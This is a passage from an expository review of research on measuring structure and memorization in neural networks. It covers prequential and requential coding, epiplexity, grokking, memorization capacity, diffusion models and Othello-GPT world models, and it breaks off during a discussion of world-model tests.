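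*PRECOCIAL* (2026) compared 26 programs that generate synthetic training data. Programs with higher epiplexity generally prepared a network better for ordinary text, while the unpredictability of their data made no difference. But within a single automated search for better programs, epiplexity was a poor guide to which program worked better. In two of three searches, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one but worked less well.

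Other work adapts the definition. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), the existing estimates don't provide a low-compute signal that a network could optimize on each batch of data, so the paper proposes a substitute formula. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply if the learner receives the simulator's code. The amount of structure therefore depends on what the learner already knows as well as on its computing power.

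*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) offers a rival definition, which counts the bits of information that a learner's internal state carries about the hidden structure of its environment. Measuring this requires a test environment whose hidden structure the experimenter knows. Where none is available, the paper uses the time-limited code instead. The two definitions can give very different amounts of structure for the same network. If the hidden structure is the choice among the 256 automaton rules, a network can hold at most 8 bits of information about it, however many gliders it has learned.

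## How can structure and memorized data be measured in a trained network?

Epiplexity counts the bits in the best time-limited model, so estimating it for a neural network requires a short description of the network. The obvious description is a file of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network with 100 million 32-bit weights takes 3.2 billion bits. Quantization, which rounds the weights, can reduce this to about 4 bits per weight, or 400 million bits, with little loss of accuracy.

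Both figures depend on the number of weights and hardly at all on what the network has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that a network with billions of weights is highly compressible if it has trained on only a few items from a random start, because the random seed, the training procedure and those items are enough to rebuild it. But its weights typically show no simple pattern, so methods that compress the weights directly miss this short description.

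### The area under the loss curve

A prequential code encodes the training data so that the receiver can recover both the data and the trained network without being sent any weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first item using the network's predicted probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it. They repeat this for every item.

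Let P_i be the network after i items and Z_i the item that comes next. The total code length is

L(data and network) = the sum over all i of log2 1/P_i(Z_i).

Each term is the network's loss, in bits, on an item it has not yet trained on. The total is the area under the curve of loss against the number of items.

Much of that area is noise. Even a perfect predictor needs bits for the unpredictable part of each item, so the total keeps growing after the network has stopped learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* removes the noise by subtracting what the same data would cost under the final network, P_M:

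structure ≈ the sum over all i of [log2 1/P_i(Z_i) − log2 1/P_M(Z_i)].

This is the part of the area above the final loss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network makes one pass through 10,000 photograph labels, 5% of which are wrong at random, and its final loss is 0.30 bits per label.

| Labels | Loss before training on them | Excess over 0.30 | Structure, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1,400 |
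| 2,001 to 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 500 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 6,001 to 10,000 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The prequential code takes 5,000 bits. The final network would need 3,000 bits for the same labels, so the estimated structure is the remaining 2,000 bits. If the correct labeling rule takes 300 bits, as in the earlier example, the estimate is nearly seven times the rule's actual length, because a slow learner makes many poor predictions before it finds even a short rule. If the labels were coin tosses, the loss would stay at 1 bit throughout a single pass, and the estimate would be zero.

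The subtraction relies on a theorem that, up to small terms, the Kolmogorov complexity of the network equals that of the data and network together minus that of the data given the network. But the two code lengths are only upper bounds on those complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. If a better code used the final network to describe the labels in 2,600 bits instead of 3,000, the estimate would rise from 2,000 bits to 2,400, even though the network was the same. The theorem also ignores running time, so it doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length could produce the network within the time limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore treats the method as a heuristic.

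### Encoding only the disagreement

Requential coding produces an actual code for a network, without subtraction. The network to be encoded is called the student. A second network, the teacher, trains on real data, and the receiver never sees this teacher. Each round has four steps.

1. Sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate batches of data from the student.
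2. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution. In the simplest version, the sender goes down the list and accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to how much likelier it is under the teacher than under the student.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate.
4. Both sides train the student on that batch, and the sender trains the teacher on more real data.

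The number sent in step 3 takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution and P the student's. This Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log2 Q/P over draws from the teacher, which equals the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's data with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the overhead per round averages at most 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, which is negligible for large batches. The code length of the final student is the total number of bits over all rounds.

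Suppose the data are single bits, and the teacher gives a probability of 95% to a 1 while the student gives 50%. A requential code then uses 0.71 bits per item. Once the student gives 90%, the requential code uses only 0.024 bits per item, whereas a prequential code would still use 0.31, nearly all of it to encode noise. The requential code is shorter because the receiver needs only data typical of the teacher, not a particular batch.

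Transmitting a network this way is usually impossible in practice because the sender would have to examine about 2^KL candidates per batch. At 0.01 bits per token (a unit of data such as a word fragment, character or pixel), a batch of half a million tokens would require about 2^5,000 candidates. Researchers can still find the code length by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the disagreements, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

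Qiu and colleagues shorten the code further in two ways. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so the student doesn't have to follow random fluctuations. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrain it to its previous loss, which usually brings its predictions closer to the student's. The code describes the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher.

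### Shorter codes for larger networks

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or images. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code, which was longer than the file of raw 32-bit weights. All the requential codes used fewer than 4 bits per weight. The area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is not a valid code length, was also much larger than the requential code length.

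More surprisingly, larger networks needed shorter codes to reach a fixed loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks, each with 77 million weights, also shortened the code at a given loss. Larger networks learn more from each item, so they need fewer bits to reach the same performance. They also use more computation to unpack the code, which Qiu and colleagues say explains part of the effect. In terms of epiplexity, the comparison varies the time limit along with the network.

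*From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains why the requential estimate is usually several times smaller than the prequential one. If the teacher were the finished network from the start, the disagreement at each step would be roughly the student's current loss minus the final loss, and the sum would be the area between the student's loss curve and the final loss. A teacher that stays just ahead of the student disagrees with it less, so the sum is smaller. The two estimates mostly rank datasets in the same order, though the paper notes that this may not always hold. The paper estimates that the requential method is 2 to 10 times slower, because the teacher has to generate data repeatedly, and recommends the prequential estimate for rough comparisons.

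### From code length to a guarantee

A valid code also limits how badly a network can do on new data. For independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the code length in bits and n the number of training examples. With 10,000 labels and δ = 1%, the added term is 0.10 for a 300-bit rule. For a hypothesis that stores all 10,000 labels it is 0.59, so the guarantee is worse than guessing. A heuristic estimate cannot replace L here, because the bound requires an actual code.

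The tokens in a text are not independent, so Qiu and colleagues use a related bound in which the penalty depends on the code length per training token. The bound covers the student network but not the teacher. For networks trained on 2 billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the number of weights grew from 1.7 million to 247 million. For networks trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the most efficient use of computing power, the bounds were tighter than those from an idealized 4-bit quantization with no loss of accuracy, and they improved with scale up to a billion weights. The number of code bits per weight fell as a power of network size. If that trend continues beyond the sizes tested, the guaranteed gap between training and test loss will shrink to zero.

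### Text, chess, images and video

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* applies requential coding to web text, chess games and small grayscale images from the CIFAR-5M collection, using networks with up to 160 million weights. Text contained the most structure, followed by chess and then images, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the images' information was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Structure was also a tiny fraction of the total for text and chess.

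The paper's main text gives the amount of data as 5 billion tokens for each kind, but a figure caption gives it as 1 billion. The appendix supports the larger figure, since it lists 5 billion tokens of test data. Qiu and colleagues later compared datasets of 5 billion tokens each and again found more structure in text than in images, and very little in random or repeating strings.

For larger datasets, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* extrapolates from published scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its amount of training data. In these formulas, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D0/D)^β, with constants D0 and β that depend on the data. The area above the final loss is then

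β/(1 − β) × D0^β × D^(1−β).

The estimated structure grows more slowly than the data. With β = 0.28, a value reported for language, doubling the data increases the estimate by about 65%. Data on which the loss falls slowly (a small β or a large D0) have more structure by this measure.

For a trillion tokens and a computing budget like that of a large language model, language again had the most structure. Video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat each other. Describing images with a learned vocabulary of visual patterns instead of raw pixels raised their estimated structure considerably. This is a reason for caution about the whole ranking, because the estimate depends on how an image is turned into tokens as well as on what it contains.

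### Prequential regret

These estimates mostly come from networks trained on each item only once. Image classifiers usually train on the same data many times, until they fit nearly every label. For this case, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes prequential regret, which is the prequential code length of the training labels minus their code length under the final network, which has trained on all of them.

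Their main theorem states that, on average, the regret is at least the number of bits of information that the trained weights contain about the labels, given the images. No code for the labels can be shorter on average than their entropy given the images. If the final network's loss on the training labels is no larger than the uncertainty about those labels that remains once the images and weights are known, then the regret, which is the code length minus this loss, is on average at least the entropy minus the remaining uncertainty. This equals the information that the weights contain about the labels, given the images.

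The condition fails if the network underfits, because its training loss is then large. It also fails under strong memorization, because the weights then identify the labels almost uniquely. The second failure matters little if the network fits its data almost perfectly, since the inequality can be wrong by at most the remaining training loss.

The information in this theorem includes only what the images don't already determine about the labels. If every label followed from its image, it would be zero, however much the network had learned. With 5% random mistakes among 10,000 labels, it is at most about 2,864 bits, reached only if the weights store all the mistakes. The full theorem adds a second term to the lower bound, which measures how much worse the successive predictions were than the true probabilities while the network was learning the rule. In principle, the theorem separates stored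 label noise from this extra prediction error, but computing either part requires the true label probabilities.

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test errors from the regret, but it never rules out any number of errors. Their proof counts the choice of m training examples out of m + n as part of the description. The bound therefore rules out a number of test errors only if a random split would produce it with a probability below δ/2 × 1/C(m+n, m), times a factor that shrinks as the regret grows. For a network without training errors, the least likely outcome is that it gets all n test examples wrong. A random split produces this with probability 1/C(m+n, m), which is above the threshold even if the regret is zero. The bound also rules nothing out for networks with training errors.

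Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used every combination of three depths, three batch sizes, three strengths of weight decay (which pushes weights towards zero), four random seeds and five samples of 15,000 images. To calculate the regret, they divided each sample into up to 40 blocks of growing size and scored each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and the gap between training and test performance was 0.92 for both loss and classification error. The best alternative measure reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. An estimate of the information in the weights alone reached only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error.

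They trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They varied the depth, the weight decay or the rate of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. The correlations were again above 0.9. The three networks with negative regret had underfitted so badly that their training accuracy was below 25%.

A high correlation was likely, however, because both quantities subtract the training loss from a loss on images the network had not trained on. The gap in loss uses the test set, while the regret per example uses blocks of the training set that the network had not yet reached. The loss on the last block, which contains about an eighth of the images, is computed using a network trained on the other seven eighths. Regret is therefore close to a direct measurement of the gap, with parts of the training set used as test data. This makes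 it useful when no test set is available, but the correlation is weak evidence that compression explains generalization.

### What happens when a network overfits

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's test loss instead of its training loss. They developed the measure to study whether further training teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. The measure can't be negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the test loss. Overfitting violates that condition and can make the measure negative.

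If both measures start from the same prequential code, their difference equals the number of examples times the gap between test and training loss. The next table extends the example of 10,000 labels, under the assumption that the prequential code comes from the first pass and that some networks then train on the same labels until they fit them all.

| Final network | Prequential code, bits | Training loss | Test loss | Regret, bits | Excess description length, bits |
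|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only, one pass | 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rule, with the wrong labels stored | 5,000 | 0 | 0.30 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| The same, but overconfident on new photographs | 5,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 5,000 | −1,000 |
| Coin-toss labels, all stored | 10,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 0 |

Regret includes both the rule and the stored labels. Excess description length leaves out the stored labels if they do no harm on new photographs. In the second row, the two measures differ by 3,000 bits, close to the 2,858 bits needed to list the mistakes. In the third row, the network has stored the same mistakes, but the measures differ by 6,000 bits because overconfidence also widens the gap. The difference is therefore a sign of memorization, but it doesn't measure how many bits the network has stored.

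Excess description length can also miss real structure. Donoway and colleagues show that what a network learns about rare inputs adds proportionally little to this measure. In the earlier labeling example, the true exceptions affect 0.5% of the photographs and would add only about 200 bits.

The requential code length, like regret, combines the rule and the stored data in one total. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code length rose faster than the training loss fell, so the guarantee was best after about one pass. They interpret this as a prediction of overfitting through memorization. Some of the rise comes from the method itself, because each training step adds bits and the code never gets shorter when the network forgets something. The low score for random strings also depends on the training schedule, because Qiu and colleagues showed the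 networks each string only once to keep them from memorizing random content.

None of these numbers alone distinguishes stored examples from learned rules. Comparing training and test loss reveals stored data only if the data don't recur in the test set. If a passage appears word for word in both sets, storing it lowers both losses, so memorization can be mistaken for structure. The same is true of the labeler's systematic mistakes in the earlier example, which recur in the test labels.

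## When do neural networks store examples, and when do they learn the rule?

Researchers who construct the training data know in advance which answers a network can only store. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts how an experiment of this kind overturned the theoretical prediction that a network with far more capacity than its training data required would mostly memorize and do badly on new data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks with millions of weights could fit random labels perfectly, yet the same kind of network did well on new examples after training on real labels. Having enough capacity to store every example therefore doesn't determine whether a network will rely on storage.

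### From stored answers to a rule

Some networks first store examples and later learn the rule for the same task. In addition modulo 113, the count returns to 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A network trained on a fifth of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums soon gets all of its training sums right but does poorly on the rest. After many more training steps on the same data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rises to 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this late jump and called it grokking.

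Listing the 2,554 training answers takes about 17,400 bits, because each answer is one of 113 numbers, while the rule, addition modulo 113, is far shorter. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that trained networks apply this rule by treating each number as an angle, with 113 as a full turn, and adding the angles. This mechanism develops smoothly during training, although accuracy on new sums rises abruptly.

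*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the late jump in test accuracy by comparing two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network that compute an answer. One stores the training answers and the other computes the rule. Training rewards a circuit for giving the right answer a high score, which takes large weights, while weight decay penalizes large weights. An efficient circuit gets high scores from small weights. In this account, a network learns the storing circuit first because that is quicker, and the rule circuit forms more slowly. If the rule circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the total penalty by strengthening it and weakening the storing circuit. In a simplified simulation, the late jump disappeared when the rule circuit was less efficient than the storing circuit, and also when the network learned both equally fast.

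The account implies a critical dataset size, above which learning the rule takes smaller weights than storing the examples. Each additional example increases the weight size needed for storage, but the rule needs the same weight size however many examples it covers. A two-part code has the same trade-off, with bits in place of weight size. Varma and colleagues tested the predictions about weight size by training networks on random labels, which can only be stored. The weights these networks needed for a given score grew with the dataset, while they stayed constant in networks that relied almost entirely on the rule.

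They also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. First, a network that has learned the rule should go back to storing examples if it continues training on a small enough subset of the data. In the experiments, accuracy on new sums dropped from perfect to near zero, at about the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory requires. Second, near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong and accuracy should settle between those extremes. This was harder to produce. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six clearly behaved this way, and one of them reached 83% on new sums.

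The theory is incomplete, because grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, has a similar bias.

### Description length during grokking

The size of a network's weights is only an indirect measure of how much information they hold. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured the information more directly by compressing networks at successive points in training. They rounded the weights and replaced each table of weights with a simpler approximation, keeping the change in training loss below a fixed tolerance. These steps discarded random detail left over from initialization and training. They then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor, and the files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive methods.

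A network's compressed size rose while it memorized and fell as it generalized. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high. Compressing the raw weights showed almost none of this rise and fall, because random detail in the weights obscured it.

The main results come from networks trained with an extra penalty that favors simple weight matrices, and the compression method exploits that same simplicity. Part of the fall in description length may therefore be a direct effect of the penalty. The compressed networks were also too large, relative to the small datasets, to give any useful guarantee about performance on new data. The experiment is evidence that description length changes at the right time, but it doesn't measure the length of the rule.

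### How much a network can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how many bits a network has stored by comparing two codes for the same text. The first code uses a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. The second uses either the reference model or the network under study, whichever gives the text the higher probability. The paper defines unintended memorization as the number of bits the second code saves. For example, if a network correctly answers a question about the value of 2^100, the answer doesn't count as memorized when the reference model can do arithmetic, because the reference model can answer it too.

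Researchers measured capacity by training small transformers on random sequences of 704 bits each, which left nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. The number of stored bits rose with the size of the dataset and then leveled off. The limit averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised capacity by less than 10%. A network with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences.

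By that measure, a language model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Most of such a model's ability to predict its training text must therefore come from patterns that many passages share.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. As the dataset grew, memorization rose until the network was full and then fell. The loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity and improved quickly beyond it. They suggest the improvement may occur because a full network has to share information between examples to save room. With the largest datasets, the networks could complete training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so a correct completion was no longer evidence that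 the network had stored the passage.

Later work gives lower and more variable figures for capacity. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They trained networks on 100,000 random strings, some of which appeared thousands of times as often as others. How often the data was repeated probably accounts for much of the difference. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a study in which networks stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the densest way to store the data.

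Nguyen and colleagues also found that networks get better at storing strings as they train, needing fewer presentations for those learned late than for those learned early. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new random ones, accuracy fell to chance but recovered faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings after seeing them once. Since random strings have no pattern in common, the network must have learned a reusable way to store them. The strings themselves seem to be stored in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, because putting the old feed-forward weights back into the retrained network partly restored its recall of the first set. Some of the reusable structure in a network may therefore be an ability to memorize rather than a law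 of the data.

### Speed matters as well as room

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports that networks trained on division modulo a prime number learned the rule without any delay, even when they were well above the size needed to store the answers. For the prime 113, the answers to half of all the problems take about 43,000 bits, which a network with around 55,000 parameters could store by the paper's own estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter. If lack of room were what forces a network to generalize, the larger networks should have memorized the answers first.

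They then timed memorizing and generalizing separately. The time to memorize was how long a network took to fit random labels with the same number of bits, and the time to generalize was how long it took to solve new division problems. Larger networks were faster at both, but memorizing sped up more. Grokking began roughly at the network size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking consistently began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

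Curves fitted to the memorization and generalization times implied that, for primes above about 168, generalizing would always be faster and no network of any size would reliably memorize first. At 197 and 199, no size did so in all ten runs, but there were five exceptions between 173 and 191. Together with the work on efficiency, these results indicate that the relative speed of memorizing and generalizing determines whether a network memorizes first, and their relative efficiency determines which it ends up doing. Filling the network, as in the experiments on text, may favor rules, but networks can learn them without it.

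### Image generators that generalize first

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They are trained to recover real images from noisy versions of them. A network with the best possible score on a finite training set would generate only copies of the images in that set. Large diffusion models have the capacity to do this, yet they usually produce new images.

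Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*) trained networks with 4 million parameters on small grayscale pictures of faces. The networks began generating good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many pictures were in the training set. They began copying training pictures after about 300 steps per picture in the set. By these figures, both would begin at the same time with around 330 pictures. With 10,000 pictures, copying would begin at about 3 million steps, which leaves a long period in which to stop training after good faces appear and before copying starts.

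Larger training sets delayed copying in the same proportion even when every step used the whole set, so that each picture had appeared equally often. The delay therefore does not come from seeing each picture less often. To reproduce individual pictures, a network has to learn a function that changes sharply around each one, and networks learn smooth functions first.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same proportionality in larger image models and in models that generate text, as reported in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. They also trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common, then gave both models the same starting noise. The models produced nearly identical images until copying began. Afterwards, their images diverged and came to resemble each model's own training set. This is unusually direct evidence that the models first learned features of faces in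 general. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) takes a related approach, using a measure based on how much a trained model depends on its particular training examples.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, consider it largely settled that diffusion models in large-scale use avoid memorization because training stops long before copying would begin. They think the open problem is what the models learn before that point. In their tests, standard measures of image quality gave almost the same result whether generated images were compared with the training images or with new ones, even after a model had started copying, so these measures can't detect copying.

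The effect of network size is less clear. Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider networks generalized and memorized sooner, by the same factor. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the period between generalization and memorization shrank as networks grew. The widest network had memorized more than 95% of its data after 4,000 passes, while the narrowest had memorized barely 10% after 100,000.

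### Separating the two inside the weights

A change to the weights that helps with only one example out of n lowers the average loss by about 1/n of the improvement on that example. Favero and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why copying takes time proportional to the size of the dataset. The same reasoning also suggests a way to find stored examples in a trained network.

If changing a network's weights slightly in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, that direction has high curvature. The loss on a single memorized example is very sensitive to changes in a few directions. These directions differ from one memorized example to the next, so they look nearly flat in an average over many examples. Directions that many examples share still have high curvature in the average.

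Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used an approximation of this average to remove the flat directions from three layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% after it. On a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell to 16%, compared with 60% for a method that has to train on the passages it should remove. The edit also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by about 0.26 bits per token.

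Before the same edit, an image classifier trained with 10% random labels gave the wrong stored label for 82% of the mislabeled images. After the edit, it did so for only 3.5%. It now gave the correct label for two thirds of the mislabeled images, although training had never paired them with that label. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. In this case, the network had already learned the rule, but the stored labels had overridden it.

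The language model lost more than its memorized passages, as the next table shows.

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorized passages | 3–16% |

The losses in mathematics were mostly in arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized many sums or calculates them with mechanisms that few other tasks use. If it calculates them, a flat direction can belong to a rule, because flatness indicates only that few examples depend on that direction.

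The results for facts support this reading. Accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. The edit removes rare but true exceptions along with the errors, as the multiplier on model bits does in the dog photographs example.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed the exact curvature of each layer in a small image classifier. Its training data included 500 images of pure noise with arbitrary labels, which the network could only memorize. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together, and no choice of directions separated them.

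When they instead gave 10% of the real photographs wrong labels, the result depended on which examples they used to compute the curvature. The high-curvature directions favored the true task if the sample contained only correctly labeled photographs. If it included mislabeled ones, the network as a whole no longer showed the separation, though some individual layers did. The method therefore works best when the user already knows which labels are right. Merullo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because they needed known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit.

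### When storing examples is the right thing to do

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that accurate prediction can depend on memorization, which the experiments above mostly treat as something to avoid or remove. Many kinds of data have a long tail of categories that are each rare but together make up a sizable share of cases. A learner that sees only one example from such a category can't tell whether the example is an error or the only evidence about a real category. If it ignores the example, it will fail on every later case of the same kind.

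Suppose half of all dog photographs show common breeds and the other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare ones. In a sample of 10,000 photographs, about 3,030 of the rare breeds appear exactly once. Those breeds make up 15% of future photographs. If no rule predicts a breed's name from its appearance, the learner can name these dogs only by storing single examples. Even if 5% of the labels are wrong at random, storing them all gives the right name for about 14% of future photographs. A wrong label causes errors only on the few photographs that resemble the stored example.

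A learner that minimizes code length has no reason to store these labels. Naming one breed among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, whether the name counts as part of the model or as noise. The total code length is the same either way, as it was for the stored flips, so a learner that follows Kolmogorov's preference for the simplest model leaves the names out. Unlike the flips, the names are needed again, and leaving them out can reduce future accuracy by up to 15%. A sequence predictor could look them up in its past data, but a network that receives one photograph at a time must keep them in its weights.

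Bernstein and colleagues cite studies suggesting that memorizing unusual examples improves performance on rare groups. But networks don't necessarily store the examples that Feldman's argument implies they should. The paper on prototypical examples reports that diffusion models tend to memorize typical cases. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) reports that language models memorize frequent sequences more easily than rare ones. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that language models memorize both repeated passages and some rare ones. The repeated passages need more copies because other training data push the weights in conflicting directions and cause forgetting.

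A network can memorize more without getting worse at handling new examples. Zhang and Emami varied the pressure to memorize while keeping each network's design and training setup the same. As the pressure increased, accuracy on examples the networks had seen rose steadily, while accuracy on new ones stayed about the same. A diffusion model, by contrast, fails at its purpose if it memorizes completely, because a model that only copies can't produce anything new. Verbatim storage can also expose private or copyrighted text, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

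Facts about the world are the clearest case of data worth storing. No general law implies that Paris is the capital of France, and a learner that treats the name as noise can't name the capital. Merullo and colleagues point out that such a fact is memorized but also general, because it applies however someone phrases the question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats factual knowledge as incompressible and estimates a model's parameter count from how much factual knowledge it has. The paper cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. A system can store fewer facts if it looks them up, which fits the small loss on questions that came with their source text.

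## Do trained models hold the laws of the world that produced their data?

To test whether a network has learned a law, researchers need a world whose law they already know. Board games are convenient because their rules are short and don't appear in a record of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines any game of this kind by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board.

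### A board inside the network

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, trained on 20 million random legal games to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, examined its internal activity with probes, which are small separate programs trained to predict a fact from that activity. A non-linear probe could identify what was on each square. When the researchers changed the activity to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

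*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a non-linear probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves. A linear probe is too simple to do that, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that one also works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is.

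Freeborn treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of both the board and the rules. The probes are direct evidence only for the board. They don't show how the network updates the board after a move or determines which moves are legal.

### Many small rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied those two steps. A move is legal if it completes at least one of 1,036 patterns, each a line of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the far end. The researchers found neurons that respond to small groups of these patterns that all make the same square legal. Such neurons in three of the layers cover 75% of the patterns by a strict standard of accuracy, and neurons across the network cover 91% by a looser one. Silencing one in the middle layers lowers the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so no single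 neuron determines the prediction.

The network seems to update the board in a similar way. One rule is roughly "if a disc lands on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belongs to the current player, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network is a collection of independent rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

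Together, these rules reproduce the game well but not perfectly. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the network's total probability for illegal moves grows during a game and reaches about 7% by move 58. They also found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones and can distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those legal only for the other player.

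### Different histories, same state

Counting legal predictions is a weak test of whether a network keeps track of the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks deep, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

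Their alternative relies on a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode about systems with finitely many states. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one but not the other, though it may have to be many steps long. This gives two tests:

- The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both.
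- The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that separate them.

A network gives every continuation some probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if each step had a probability above 1%. The compression test is strict, because a pair of histories fails if the network allows even one continuation after the first but not the second. A pair can fail because a single step has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other.

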